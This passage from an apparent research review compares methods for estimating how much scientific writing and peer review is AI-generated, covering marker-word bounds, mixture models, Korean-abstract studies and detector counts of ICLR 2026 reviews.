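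They argue that their bound is tight because nearly all texts contain a word from the best set. AI-edited texts contain one at least as often as the average text, so *m* must be close to 1. This doesn't quite guarantee a tight bound, because *h* is also close to 1 for such a set. If 94% of human texts and 99% of AI-edited texts contain one of the words, the estimate is still a sixth too low, which makes the method conservative.

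### What the simulation tests

Holzwarth and colleagues checked the method by simulating 100,000 texts from before language models and 100,000 from after, using 500 marker words. The average marker word appeared in 4% of human texts, and AI-edited texts used each one between 1.5 and 6 times as often. The estimate was within two percentage points of the true share of AI-edited texts for every share from 0 to 100%.

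This is good evidence that the search finds a large enough set, and that picking the highest of many bounds adds little error with so many texts. But the simulated texts satisfy the method's assumptions by design. In the simulation, words occur independently, every AI-edited text is edited equally heavily, and human writers never change their habits.

If these assumptions fail because some texts were only lightly edited, the estimate will be too low. In the example's large set, if half of the AI-edited texts had only a light edit and contained an average of 2.5 of the words instead of 6, the estimate would fall from 59% to 41%.

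Unexpected changes in human writing can make the estimate too high. If people started using the words 25% more often than the trend predicts, so that a human text contained 2.5 of them on average, the estimate would rise from 59% to 75%. If nobody used AI, the same change would produce an estimate of 39%, although the plain frequency gap would be only 5 points. The method gets closer to the true share than the gap does, but it also magnifies errors in the trend.

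### From a trace to a whole paper

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1.19 million open-access papers. The passages in the lower half of the table are random extracts of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

| Estimated share with AI writing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Whole Discussion section | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
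| Whole Methods section | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Passage from the Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Passage from the Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| Passage from anywhere in the paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% counts papers with some trace of a language model anywhere in the text, not papers written entirely by models. A random passage has a 40% chance of showing a trace, so in the papers with at least one trace, slightly under half of the passages show one on average.

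The difference between sections fits how people probably use the tools. A Discussion interprets results and relates them to other work, so it contains more text that a model can rephrase than a Methods section, which consists largely of quantities, product names and standard procedures. The share is much higher for whole Methods sections than for passages from them, which suggests that in many papers people used models on only part of the section.

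The standard errors of two to four points for December 2025 understate the uncertainty. The average of the four section estimates, weighted by each section's typical length, implies that about 49% of random passages contain AI writing, nine points more than the direct estimate of 40%. Typical lengths are only approximate weights, but a gap that large suggests the method recovers a larger fraction of the AI writing in some kinds of text than in others.

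Kyle Siler's 2026 study of 7.3 million articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS found lower shares in full papers, at 12% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Siler measured how many marker words each article contains per 1,000 words, compared the distribution with that of articles from before language models, and counted the overlap as human writing. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, this underestimates the share, because some AI-edited articles use marker words no more often than some human ones.

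The objection is sound, and the correction it implies is plausible. A true share of 77% would produce Siler's 57% if about a quarter of the distribution for AI-edited articles overlapped with the human one. Siler's collection, unlike the other, is also not limited to biomedicine, so overlap need not explain the whole difference. Both studies found a steep rise in each year.

### Differences between countries

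Holzwarth and colleagues also estimated the share for each country, using the same 251 words for all of them.

| First author's country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Spain | 86% | 97% | 70% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
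| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. In the UK, 5% of papers in 2025 contained none of the words, and the estimate implies that about 7% would have without AI. If the right figure were 6%, the UK's share would be 17%, and at 8% it would be 38%. China's share is much less sensitive to this figure, because 3% of its papers had none of the words when about 17% would have been expected. Raising or lowering the expected figure by a point changes China's share by only a point.

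The assumption that every AI-edited paper contains a marker word also matters more for the UK. If 2% of AI-edited papers contained no marker word, the UK's share would rise from 28% to about 40%, and China's from 82% to about 93%. Japan's figure is probably too low for a similar reason, since 14% of its papers still contained none of the words in 2025.

The country figures also show that the totals are biased upward. The estimated share is 37% in countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere. Weighted by numbers of papers, the two average about 61%, but the same words give 68% when all papers are analysed together. The combined figure is higher because authors outside the English-speaking countries used the marker words less before 2023 and now use AI more. They wrote most of the papers that would have lacked the words without AI, so the method gives them extra weight.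 The "these" example assumed no such link between AI use and earlier use of the words. The 89% is probably biased upward too, but the amount is uncertain because the mix of countries in 2025 may differ from that in the whole collection.

### Korean abstracts

If language models caused the change in English, similar changes should appear in other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* tested this on 398,296 abstracts from 2,282 journals, dated from 2018 to August 2026. The study should be read with caution because AI agents wrote all of its code and English text under the direction of its single author. The author has published the code and word counts, so others can check the arithmetic.

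Korean verbs take many endings, so the study counted dictionary forms. It found no change in 2023 and a rise beginning in the second half of 2024, about a year after the English abstracts of the same articles started to change. By 2026 the verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with the 5.3% expected from the 2018–2022 trend. The plainer verb *araboda* ("look into") had fallen to 1.3%, compared with the 5.7% expected.

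For 2026, the study used 47 words chosen from one half of the journals and counted in the other half. They appeared in 60.1% of abstracts, compared with an expected 27.0%, which gives a lower bound of 33%. The bounds for 2024 and 2025 were 7.8% and 20.6%. Dividing the 2026 gap by 1 − h, as in the "these" example, raises the bound to 45%.

The placebo tests, which applied the method to years before ChatGPT, produced false gaps of at most 2.9 points. The largest came from extending a trend four years ahead, the same distance as from 2022 to 2026. So ordinary drift in wording can explain only a small part of the 33 points.

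A change in research topics could explain more, because some of the 47 words might name subjects. Three language models labelled each word as style, topic or ambiguous. The bound fell to 14.7 points with only the 12 words that all three labelled as style, and to 24.9 points with the 22 words that none labelled as topic. A smaller set of words matches fewer abstracts whatever the words mean, so the lower figure doesn't show that topics account for more than half of the original gap. Random sets of 12 words from the same 47 would show how much of the drop comes from size alone. The labels are also unreliable, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.24.

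In a second check, the study paired each 2026 abstract with the older abstract from the same journal whose title was most similar. The marker words appeared in 26.0% of these older abstracts and in 26.1% of all older abstracts from those journals. If topics had driven the rise, the words should have appeared in a larger share of the paired abstracts than of the older abstracts overall. Most of the title matches were loose, so this is modest evidence, but like the first check, it suggests that wording changed as well as subject matter.

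News writing has changed less clearly. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1 mini complete news sentences and identified the 20 words the model most overused in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in the news in 26 languages and less common in 8, including Korean, with an average rise of 15.1%. According to the Korean study, the rise it measured had barely begun when that news collection ended, and journalists and academics use different vocabulary.

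The Korean study also applied the method to 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts but could not calculate a bound. The largest gap for any word in 2025 was 3.7 points, smaller than the false gap of 9.1 points that the method had produced for 2022. The method was too noisy to use because the collection was smaller and its mix of journals kept changing.

### The estimate on a second collection

The Korean study also rebuilt the method of Holzwarth and colleagues on Korean text. Their choice of cut-off may have introduced error, because they looked for the highest bound for 2025 and then reported it as the 2025 estimate. The highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high.

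The Korean study got 48.6% for 2025 and 81.1% for 2026 when it chose the cut-off on the same half of the journals that it measured, and 41.9% and 72.1% when it chose the cut-off on the other half. Some of this gap may be due to chance differences between the halves. The gap is larger than any in the simulation, perhaps because each half had only 16,000 to 20,000 abstracts, but it suggests that the English figures may be somewhat too high.

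Placebo years before ChatGPT gave estimates between −1.4% and 7.1%. In most of them, hardly any word had risen enough to meet the study's rule for choosing words, so the study had to loosen the rule to get an estimate. The method therefore does not turn ordinary changes in vocabulary into shares of 50% or more, at least up to three years ahead. But this test can't detect changes in human writing that ChatGPT itself caused.

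### Is a change in wording a measure of AI use?

Topaz and Bahl object to using word frequencies at all to estimate the share of AI use. According to the Korean study, they argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of prevalence. Calibrating the word counts would require testing them on recent papers whose authors' use of AI is known, and few such records exist.

The Korean study approximated such a test by having five language models produce 1,437 abstracts from 2019 articles in several ways. It then counted how many contained one of the 47 words and worked out what AI share would explain how many real 2026 abstracts did.

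| What the model did | Its abstracts with one of the 47 words | Implied AI share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an abstract of normal length from a title | 61–70% | 77–97% |
| Rewrote a human draft | 40–48% | Above 100% |
| Polished a human abstract | 26–35% | Above 100% or undefined |

For example, if AI abstracts contain one of the words 68% of the time, the share equation gives 0.33 / (0.68 − 0.27), or about 80%. A share above 100% is impossible, so a result that high means this kind of use cannot account for the observed change by itself. Polishing has almost no effect on the count, since 24% of the original human abstracts already contained one of the words.

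These results support Topaz and Bahl's main point that the same word counts fit quite different shares depending on how authors use the models. Each condition had only 60 to 100 test abstracts. The objection is much weaker against the 33%, which requires no value for *m*. It applies more strongly to the 89%, because Holzwarth and colleagues never measured how often AI-edited papers contain their marker words. They rely partly on surveys in which researchers report similarly high use. If polishing is as hard to detect in English as in Korean, their method also misses much of it, and "AI writing" in their results mostly means heavier rewriting.

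The word *gujojeok* ("structural") rose from 2.4% of Korean abstracts in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, but none of the models used it in more than 6% of their abstracts. Either authors used other tools or prompts, or people changed their own writing. The 33% figure does not depend on *gujojeok*, which is not among the 47 words. Still, its rise shows that a word can become more common along with the AI markers without an obvious source in the models' output.

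### People who write like the models, and people who avoid it

Human imitation is the most serious threat to the high estimates, because it would raise *h* above the old trend. Researchers can look for it in speech, since people don't have a model edit their conversation. According to the Korean study, Yakura and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks and found that the use of words such as "delve" in spontaneous speech rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

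Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked only at unscripted conversation. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. The AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average, while a set of synonyms rose by 3%, which could be chance. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which was not a statistically significant increase, and "crucial" became less common.

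A rise of 23% is close to the 25% in the invented example, which raised the estimate from 59% to 75%. If scientists' own writing changed as much as these speakers' vocabulary, the published estimates could be well above the true shares. The effect would be smallest for the highest estimates. The same proportional change in the number of texts without a marker word would lower the 89% estimate to about 82%, but it could account for all of the 19% estimated for 2023.

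The podcast result probably overstates the danger. Anderson and colleagues chose words known for rapid growth, while the sets used for full papers include many ordinary words. One of the five words with a significant increase was "align", which people in technology also use when discussing whether AI systems share human goals, a subject that became much more popular after 2022. The mix of speech also changed, since one podcast, *Lex Fridman*, grew from 2.25 million words in the earlier period to 3.61 million in the later one.

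The Korean abstracts provide some evidence for direct editing. In 2019, the plain verb *salpyeoboda* ("take a look at") was about equally common in abstracts with and without the rising words. By 2026, it appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with rising words and 12.7% of those without. A model that rewrites a whole abstract at once would be expected to produce this pattern, since it would replace plain words as it adds formal ones. People who pick up new words one at a time would be less likely to, though an author who adopts the whole style could.

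Other authors do the opposite and avoid words that readers associate with AI. Geng and Trotta found that use of "delve" declined after it became notorious, while less famous marker words continued to rise. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, found the same contrast in 638,937 preprints from arXiv and medRxiv, a server for medical papers. "Delve" and "insight" rose and then fell, but "across", which few people would think to delete from a draft, kept rising.

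The estimates are too low when authors avoid marker words. If they delete "delves" from a model's draft, the AI-edited text loses a marker. If they also stop using the word in their own prose, *h* falls below the trend. A large set of marker words is fairly resistant to this, because a text counts if it contains any one of them.

### Old word lists and an old trend

The words that models overuse also change over time. In the Korean study, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, used the verb for "contribute" in 77% of its abstracts, compared with 5% to 6% for two OpenAI models from 2026. The share of real abstracts containing the verb rose to 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026. A Korean model from late 2024 also used it heavily, so the difference seems to depend more on the model's age than on the company that made it. Some decline in real abstracts was likely anyway, because words picked for an extreme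 rise in one year tend to fall back in the next.

The English abstracts of the same Korean articles show how quickly a fixed word list can become outdated. A list of 33 well-known markers, including "delve" and "showcase", matched about 10% of abstracts before 2023, 41% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. The study's own list, built from the 2026 abstracts, matched 49% in 2025 and 64% in 2026. Someone using only the older list would conclude that AI use had fallen. Holzwarth and colleagues chose their cut-off with data from 2025, but their words still come from a list based on 2024.

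The trend in human writing also becomes less reliable the further researchers extend it. In the placebo tests with only two base years, the false gap for any single style word was at most 1.4 points one year ahead and 6.3 points four years ahead. Longer base periods and sets of rarer words gave smaller errors. Even so, an estimate for 2026 depends on a guess about four years of change in human writing. Researchers can replace an old word list by studying newer models, but they can't update the human trend from newer papers, which may contain AI text.

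## Adjective shifts and mixture models in peer reviews

In reviews for the 2024 ICLR conference, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" as in earlier years, 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". Liang and colleagues based the founding study of AI text in peer reviews on shifts like these. The reviews were written in 2023, ChatGPT's first year, so the figures describe early use.

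Their mixture model uses a sample of AI text to measure how often such text contains each word, so it can estimate the share of AI text. A frequency gap gives only a lower bound on that share.

### From adjectives to a share

The human sample contains 40,132 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. GPT-4 wrote the reviews in the AI sample from the same papers, so differences in wording between the two samples come mostly from the writer and not from the topic.

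They then counted adjectives. For each adjective *t*, p(t) is the fraction of human sentences that contain it and q(t) is the fraction of AI sentences that do. Repeats within a sentence count once. The probability of a sentence *x* under the human sample is

P(x) = [product of p(t) over the adjectives in x] × [product of 1 − p(t) over the adjectives not in x]

and Q(x) is the same expression with q(t) in place of p(t). If a fraction *a* of the sentences come from a model, the probability of seeing sentence *x* is (1 − a)P(x) + a·Q(x). Multiplying these probabilities over all *n* sentences gives the probability of the whole collection. The product is extremely small, so statisticians work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood:

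L(a) = Σᵢ log[(1 − a)P(xᵢ) + a·Q(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th sentence and the sum runs from 1 to *n*. The two samples fix P and Q, so *a* is the only unknown. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of *a* that makes L(a) largest, and so makes the observed sentences most probable.

Suppose there is only one adjective, which appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 3% of AI sentences, and that 40 of 10,000 new sentences (0.4%) contain it. The log-likelihood is −264.9 for a share of 5%, −260.8 for 10.3% and −267.6 for 20%. The peak is at 10.3%, which is also what the share equation gives:

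a = (0.4 − 0.1) / (3 − 0.1) ≈ 0.103

Each adjective alone would give a slightly different estimate. Maximum likelihood estimation combines the evidence from all of them, giving the most weight to words whose rates differ most between the two samples.

The formula for P(x) treats adjectives as independent, which they are not. If two adjectives are each 30 times as common in AI sentences as in human ones, the formula makes a sentence with both 900 times as probable in AI text as in human text. But a person who calls a paper "commendable" may be quite likely to add "meticulous", which would make the second word weaker evidence than the formula implies. Liang and colleagues accept this error because there are too many possible sentences to measure the probability of each one.

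Liang and colleagues chose adjectives because these gave more stable results than adverbs, verbs or nouns. A likely reason is that adjectives depend more on style, while nouns depend more on the research topic. Some adjectives are technical too, so the researchers removed any term that authors had listed as a keyword for their papers.

### Tests on known mixtures

To test the method, the researchers mixed AI reviews with human reviews for ICLR 2023, which were finished before ChatGPT's release. The method estimated an AI share of 1.6% when the mixture contained no AI text, 10.5% when the true share was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%. It therefore slightly overestimates the share when there is little AI text and slightly underestimates it when there is a lot. Results were similar on reviews from two other conferences, NeurIPS (machine learning) and CoRL (robotics), although the method's sample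 of human reviews came only from ICLR.

Liang and colleagues also ran detectors on individual sentences from the same mixtures and used the fraction flagged as an estimate of the AI-generated share. One detector, RADAR, flagged over 99% of sentences whatever the mixture, and another flagged at most 0.3%. A classifier they trained on the same reviews did better, but its error reached 6.2 percentage points on ICLR and 11.2 on NeurIPS.

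That comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, because Liang and colleagues did not correct its flags for known error rates. On ICLR it flagged 1.1% of sentences when none were AI text and 18.8% when a quarter were, which implies a sensitivity of about 72%. With these two values, the share equation recovers the true ICLR shares almost exactly. But on NeurIPS the same correction would give 18% for a true share of 25%, while the adjective method gave 24.1%. The adjective method's advantage over a corrected classifier is therefore that it stays more accurate when the conference changes.

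### What the reviews showed

The estimated share of AI sentences was 10.6% at ICLR 2024, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023 and 6.5% at CoRL 2023. A year earlier, before ChatGPT, the estimates for the same conferences were 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4%. Adjusting for the method's errors on the known mixtures lowers the later estimates to about 10%, 8% and 5%. The highest estimate, 16.9%, was for the 2023 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), whose reviewers study language technology.

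The published margins of error, ±0.2 points for ICLR and ±0.5 for EMNLP, cover only chance variation between samples of sentences. The results varied by much more than these margins when Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of words.

| Words used | Largest error on known mixtures | ICLR 2024 | NeurIPS 2023 | CoRL 2023 | EMNLP 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 2.4 points | 10.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 16.9% |
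| Adverbs | 5.1 points | 9.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Verbs | 4.7 points | 13.5% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| Nouns | 5.8 points | 12.5% | 10.2% | 12.4% | 25.5% |

All four kinds of words show a clear rise after ChatGPT wherever there are earlier reviews to compare, so the rise does not depend on a few adjectives. The estimated share of AI-generated text is less certain, especially for EMNLP, where estimates run from 11.7% to 25.5%. EMNLP is also the only one of the four conferences without earlier reviews in the data. Its reviewers may always have written differently from the ICLR reviewers in the human sample, so we can't tell how much of the 16.9% the method would have reported in 2022. Liang and colleagues suggest that language researchers took up the tools early, which is plausible, but the missing baseline may account for some of the difference between EMNLP and the other conferences.

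Liang and colleagues built separate human and AI samples for reviews from 15 Nature Portfolio journals, where the estimate rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. They consider this rise too small to count as evidence of AI use, since their error on known mixtures was about one point. The result is also weak evidence that these reviewers avoided ChatGPT. The study sorted at least the earlier Nature reviews by the date the journal accepted the paper. If it did the same for 2023, some of that year's reviews were written before ChatGPT's release, because journal reviewing often takes many months.

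Within ICLR 2024, the estimates ranged from 5.0% for papers on causal reasoning to 20.9% for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Some of this range may reflect subject matter. The method compares every field with the same average human reviewer, but people may use words such as "comprehensive" and "valuable" more often when reviewing a dataset than when reviewing a proof. Estimates for the same fields before ChatGPT would show how large this effect is.

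### Late, unsure and silent reviewers

Liang and colleagues also split the reviews into groups and estimated the share in each.

| Reviews | ICLR 2024 | NeurIPS 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted more than three days before the deadline | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| Submitted in the last three days | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| Contain "et al.", a sign of citations | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Do not contain "et al." | 12.8% | 10.2% |
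| Reviewer reported higher confidence | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| Reviewer reported low confidence | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| Reviewer replied four or more times in the discussion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Reviewer never replied | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Least similar to the paper's other reviews | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most similar to the paper's other reviews | 13.1% | 11.6% |

The AI share of reviews varied most with how often reviewers responded during the discussion period, after authors had answered their reviews (the rebuttal). Reviewers who never responded had almost four times the AI share of those who responded most at ICLR, and nearly seven times at NeurIPS. Reviewers' confidence had the weakest link with AI share. At CoRL and EMNLP, the difference between unsure and confident reviewers was within the margin of error.

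These are correlations, and each could arise even if ChatGPT does not change how reviewers behave. A researcher with too many papers to review is likely to start late, use a chatbot to save time and skip the discussion. Poor knowledge of a subject may make reviewers both unsure of their judgment and more likely to ask a model for help. Liang and colleagues point out that people who use ChatGPT may be people who would have cited little anyway. The citation result is also partly due to how models write. They seldom cite papers in reviews, so reviews without "et al." will include more AI text even if no reviewer has changed their habits.

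The result on similarity has the most serious implication, because conferences ask several people to review each paper to get different opinions. Liang and colleagues converted each review into an embedding, averaged the embeddings for each paper, and compared the reviews closest to the average with those furthest from it. The closest reviews contained more AI text. This could mean that models make feedback more uniform. But a vague human review that mostly summarises the paper would also be close to the average, and a busy reviewer might write one with or without a chatbot. Running the same comparison on reviews from before ChatGPT would help separate these explanations, because any difference in those reviews could not come from AI.

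### The same method on scientific papers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a much larger body of text in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They used 1,121,912 papers dated January 2020 to September 2024, of which 861,253 came from arXiv, 205,094 from bioRxiv (a server for biology papers) and 55,565 from Nature Portfolio journals. They took up to 2,000 papers a month from each source or arXiv field.

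The researchers had a model reduce a human-written paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from the outline. A model given only a paper's title has to invent results, so its text would differ from the real paper for reasons unrelated to style. Using an outline keeps the content nearly constant and imitates an author who notes down the main points and lets a chatbot write the prose. The researchers also switched from counting only adjectives to counting all words, because this gave steadier estimates from the same number of papers.

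The human word rates came from papers written in 2020. In tests on mixtures made with papers from January to November 2022, the error stayed below 3.5 points, so two years of ordinary change in scientific language did little harm to the estimates.

| Field | Before ChatGPT, November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
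| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature Portfolio journals | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The percentages are again shares of sentences. The rise began about five months after ChatGPT's release. As with the reviews, the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones, so the true difference between computer science and mathematics is probably somewhat larger than the table shows. Within computer-science papers, abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions contained more AI text than sections on methods and experiments.

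The estimated share of AI-generated text in computer-science abstracts was moderately higher for some groups of papers. It was 22.9% when the first author had posted at least three preprints in a year and 20.0% when they had posted fewer. It was 22.0% for papers of up to 5,000 words and 19.3% for longer ones. The largest gap was between abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, at 23.0%, and the rest, at 18.7%.

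Liang and colleagues found that papers with a lot of AI text were noticeably more similar to papers from 2023 than other papers were, but about equally similar to papers from 2022. This suggests that chatbots are making abstracts more alike. Another possible explanation is that researchers in crowded fields write similar papers and also use chatbots more because they are in a hurry, but then their papers should also have been unusually similar to those from 2022. However, authors who use chatbots could also have moved into newly crowded topics in 2023.

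The method needs only old texts and a model that can imitate them, so it is easy to apply to other kinds of writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) also applied it to consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations.

### Why two teams got 18% and 35%

The main objection to mixture models is that their sample of AI text may not represent how scientists actually use language models. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, the preprint of their PubMed study. Their excess-word method avoids the problem because it needs no AI text.

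Holzwarth and colleagues illustrate the objection with two studies of computer-science abstracts on arXiv. Liang and colleagues put the AI share at about 18% in February 2024. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, put it at about 35% for abstracts posted between October 2023 and early January 2024. AI use was growing, so the later estimate should have been higher.

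Geng and Trotta gave GPT-3.5 abstracts from 2022 with the instruction "Revise the following sentences". For each word, they calculated how much the revision changed its frequency:

change rate = (frequency after revision / frequency before revision) − 1

When ChatGPT revises abstracts, it changes how often each word appears. In computer science, for example, revision cut "is" from 2.01 to 1.73 uses per abstract, a change rate of −14%. If ChatGPT has revised a fraction *a* of all abstracts, each word's frequency should change by *a* times its change rate. Geng and Trotta chose the value of *a* that best fits many words at once, including words that become rarer.

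The estimated share depends on the prompt used in the simulation. If another prompt had changed every word twice as much, the same shift in real abstracts would have implied half the share. The real changes may have been stronger than the simulated ones. In arXiv abstracts as a whole, the frequency of "is" fell by more than 10% during 2023. It fell by 14% in the simulation, so the real drop, taken alone, would imply that ChatGPT had revised about 70% of abstracts, far above the estimate for any field. Either authors used prompts that changed the text more, or something else also made "is" less common.

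Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they generated their AI text. Liang and colleagues had a model write new paragraphs from outlines, while Geng and Trotta had one revise finished sentences. Revision leaves many of the original words in place, so each revised abstract shifts the word counts less, and more revised abstracts are needed to produce the same total shift. In effect, Geng and Trotta's 35% is based on authors lightly revising their abstracts with a model, and Liang and colleagues' 18% on authors having a model write from notes, so both figures could describe the same abstracts. Geng and Trotta call their figure an "impact" relative to one simple prompt, and note that it could exceed 100% if real users gave more precise instructions.

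The studies differed in more than the prompt, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap the prompt caused. Geng and Trotta fitted average word counts per abstract, while Liang and colleagues fitted the presence of words in each sentence. They also used different sets of words and different years for the human rates.

The gap between Liang and colleagues' 17.5% and Geng and Trotta's 35% remains after accounting for their units. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports the lower figure as the share of computer-science preprints containing AI-modified text, but Liang and colleagues estimated a share of sentences. If authors who used AI had it write half of their sentences, 18% of sentences would correspond to 36% of abstracts. However, Geng and Trotta's 35% is also close to a share of text, because a half-revised abstract moves their average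 word counts only half as far as a fully revised one.

### How robust are the estimates to the prompt and the model?

Both teams tested their methods with a second prompt. Liang and colleagues generated their sample of AI reviews with a short prompt, then tested their method on reviews generated with a long one that explained in detail how to assess originality, quality and clarity. The largest error rose from 2.4 to 3.9 points. Geng and Trotta replaced "Revise the following sentences" with "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper". Most of their estimates were then too high, though the errors stayed small when the mixture contained little AI text.

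These tests are reassuring about the wording of a request, but less so about the material the model works from, because the model in the test on reviews received the full paper both times. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Synthetic Text Detectors for Academic Writing* (2024) argues that the content supplied with a request, such as the title of a real paper, changes the resulting text and makes detectors less reliable, while the wording matters little by comparison. If that also holds for word counts, the gap between 18% and 35% is easier to understand, because one model worked from an outline and the other from a finished abstract.

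Expanding outlines into full text did change the content. When a quarter of the text was expanded this way, the method's estimate was between 20.5% and 22.7%. Correcting only grammar and typos raised the estimate by less than one percentage point. Most real use probably falls between these two cases, with a model rephrasing a complete draft, and the method might count anything from a small part of such text to nearly all of it.

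The estimates also depend on which model generates the AI sample. When Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, the estimate rose from 10.6% to 16.3% for ICLR 2024 and from 16.9% to 24.0% for EMNLP. They describe the findings as consistent, which is true of the trend but overstates how closely the levels agree.

In their tests on known mixtures, estimates based on the GPT-3.5 sample overstated the share of GPT-4 text by up to 5.4 points, probably because GPT-4 uses the telltale adjectives more heavily. If all the AI text at ICLR came from GPT-4, the higher figure of 16.3% means a true share of about 12%, close to the original estimate of 10.6%. If it all came from GPT-3.5, the true share is about 15%. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when reviewers wrote these texts, so the original estimate may well be too low.

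One response is to cover more kinds of use. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) trained 48 models, each for a particular field and prompt, to distinguish human-written abstracts from GPT-revised versions. Applied to 627,384 arXiv papers, the models put the share of GPT-revised abstracts by the end of 2023 at about 22% in computer science, 10% in physics and 3.5% in mathematics. The computer-science figure lies between the other two estimates. The models scored above 96% on standard measures of accuracy, but they were tested on revisions that the researchers had generated themselves, so the scores can't show how well the prompts match what authors type.

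Comparisons between fields are more reliable than the estimate for any single field, because a sample of AI text that overstates how much models change the wording lowers every field's estimate by roughly the same proportion. This holds only if the fields use models in similar ways, and the same condition applies to comparisons of frequency gaps between countries.

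## Detector counts on peer reviews and manuscripts since 2024

The mixture-model estimates for peer reviews end with reviews written in 2023. Most later counts come from detectors, which label each review or paper separately, so these counts measure a share of documents rather than a share of sentences. Conference organisers have since acted on the labels given to individual texts.

### The ICLR 2026 count

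In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward to anyone who would scan the papers and reviews of the 2026 ICLR conference for AI text. He had received long reviews full of bullet points that asked for unusual statistical analyses, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram Labs, replied the next day. Pangram then used a detector it sells, so it stood to gain from the attention.

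Pangram screened 75,800 ICLR reviews and 19,490 submitted papers for AI-generated text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews (21%) were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI use. The detector scored the papers segment by segment. It classified more than half of the text as AI-generated in 9% of submissions, and it classified 61% of submissions as mostly human-written. The count for papers is slightly low because ICLR had already removed some fully AI-generated ones.

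To measure false positives, Emi ran the same detector on reviews from 2022. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated, about one in 10,000 heavily edited and one in 1,000 lightly edited. These rates may be slightly too low, because Pangram trains on peer reviews and its training data may have included some of these. But even a false-positive rate of 1% would lower the 21% by less than a percentage point, so mistakes on purely human reviews can't explain the result.

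It is less clear what else the "fully AI-generated" label covers. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers. They then ran Pangram 3.0, the commercial version of the EditLens model that Emi used.

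| How the review was made | Labelled "AI" by Pangram |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% |
| A model expanded a person's main points, with the paper at hand | 92.6% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and a basic prompt | 97.0% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and an elaborate prompt | 99.3% |

The 3.1% applies to reviews polished with a prompt to preserve the content. When the prompt lacked that instruction or included the paper, models often added new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the resulting reviews "AI". If a third of ICLR reviewers had polished their drafts, polishing would account for about one of the 21 percentage points at the 3.1% rate, or about seven at the 20% rate.

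Reviewers who wrote notes and had a model expand them could account for much more of the 21%, since Pangram would label nearly all of their reviews "AI". Saha and colleagues therefore argue that the figure probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. It is a much safer estimate of how many reviews a model put into words than of how many reviewers let a model judge the paper.

### Counting ideas instead of wording

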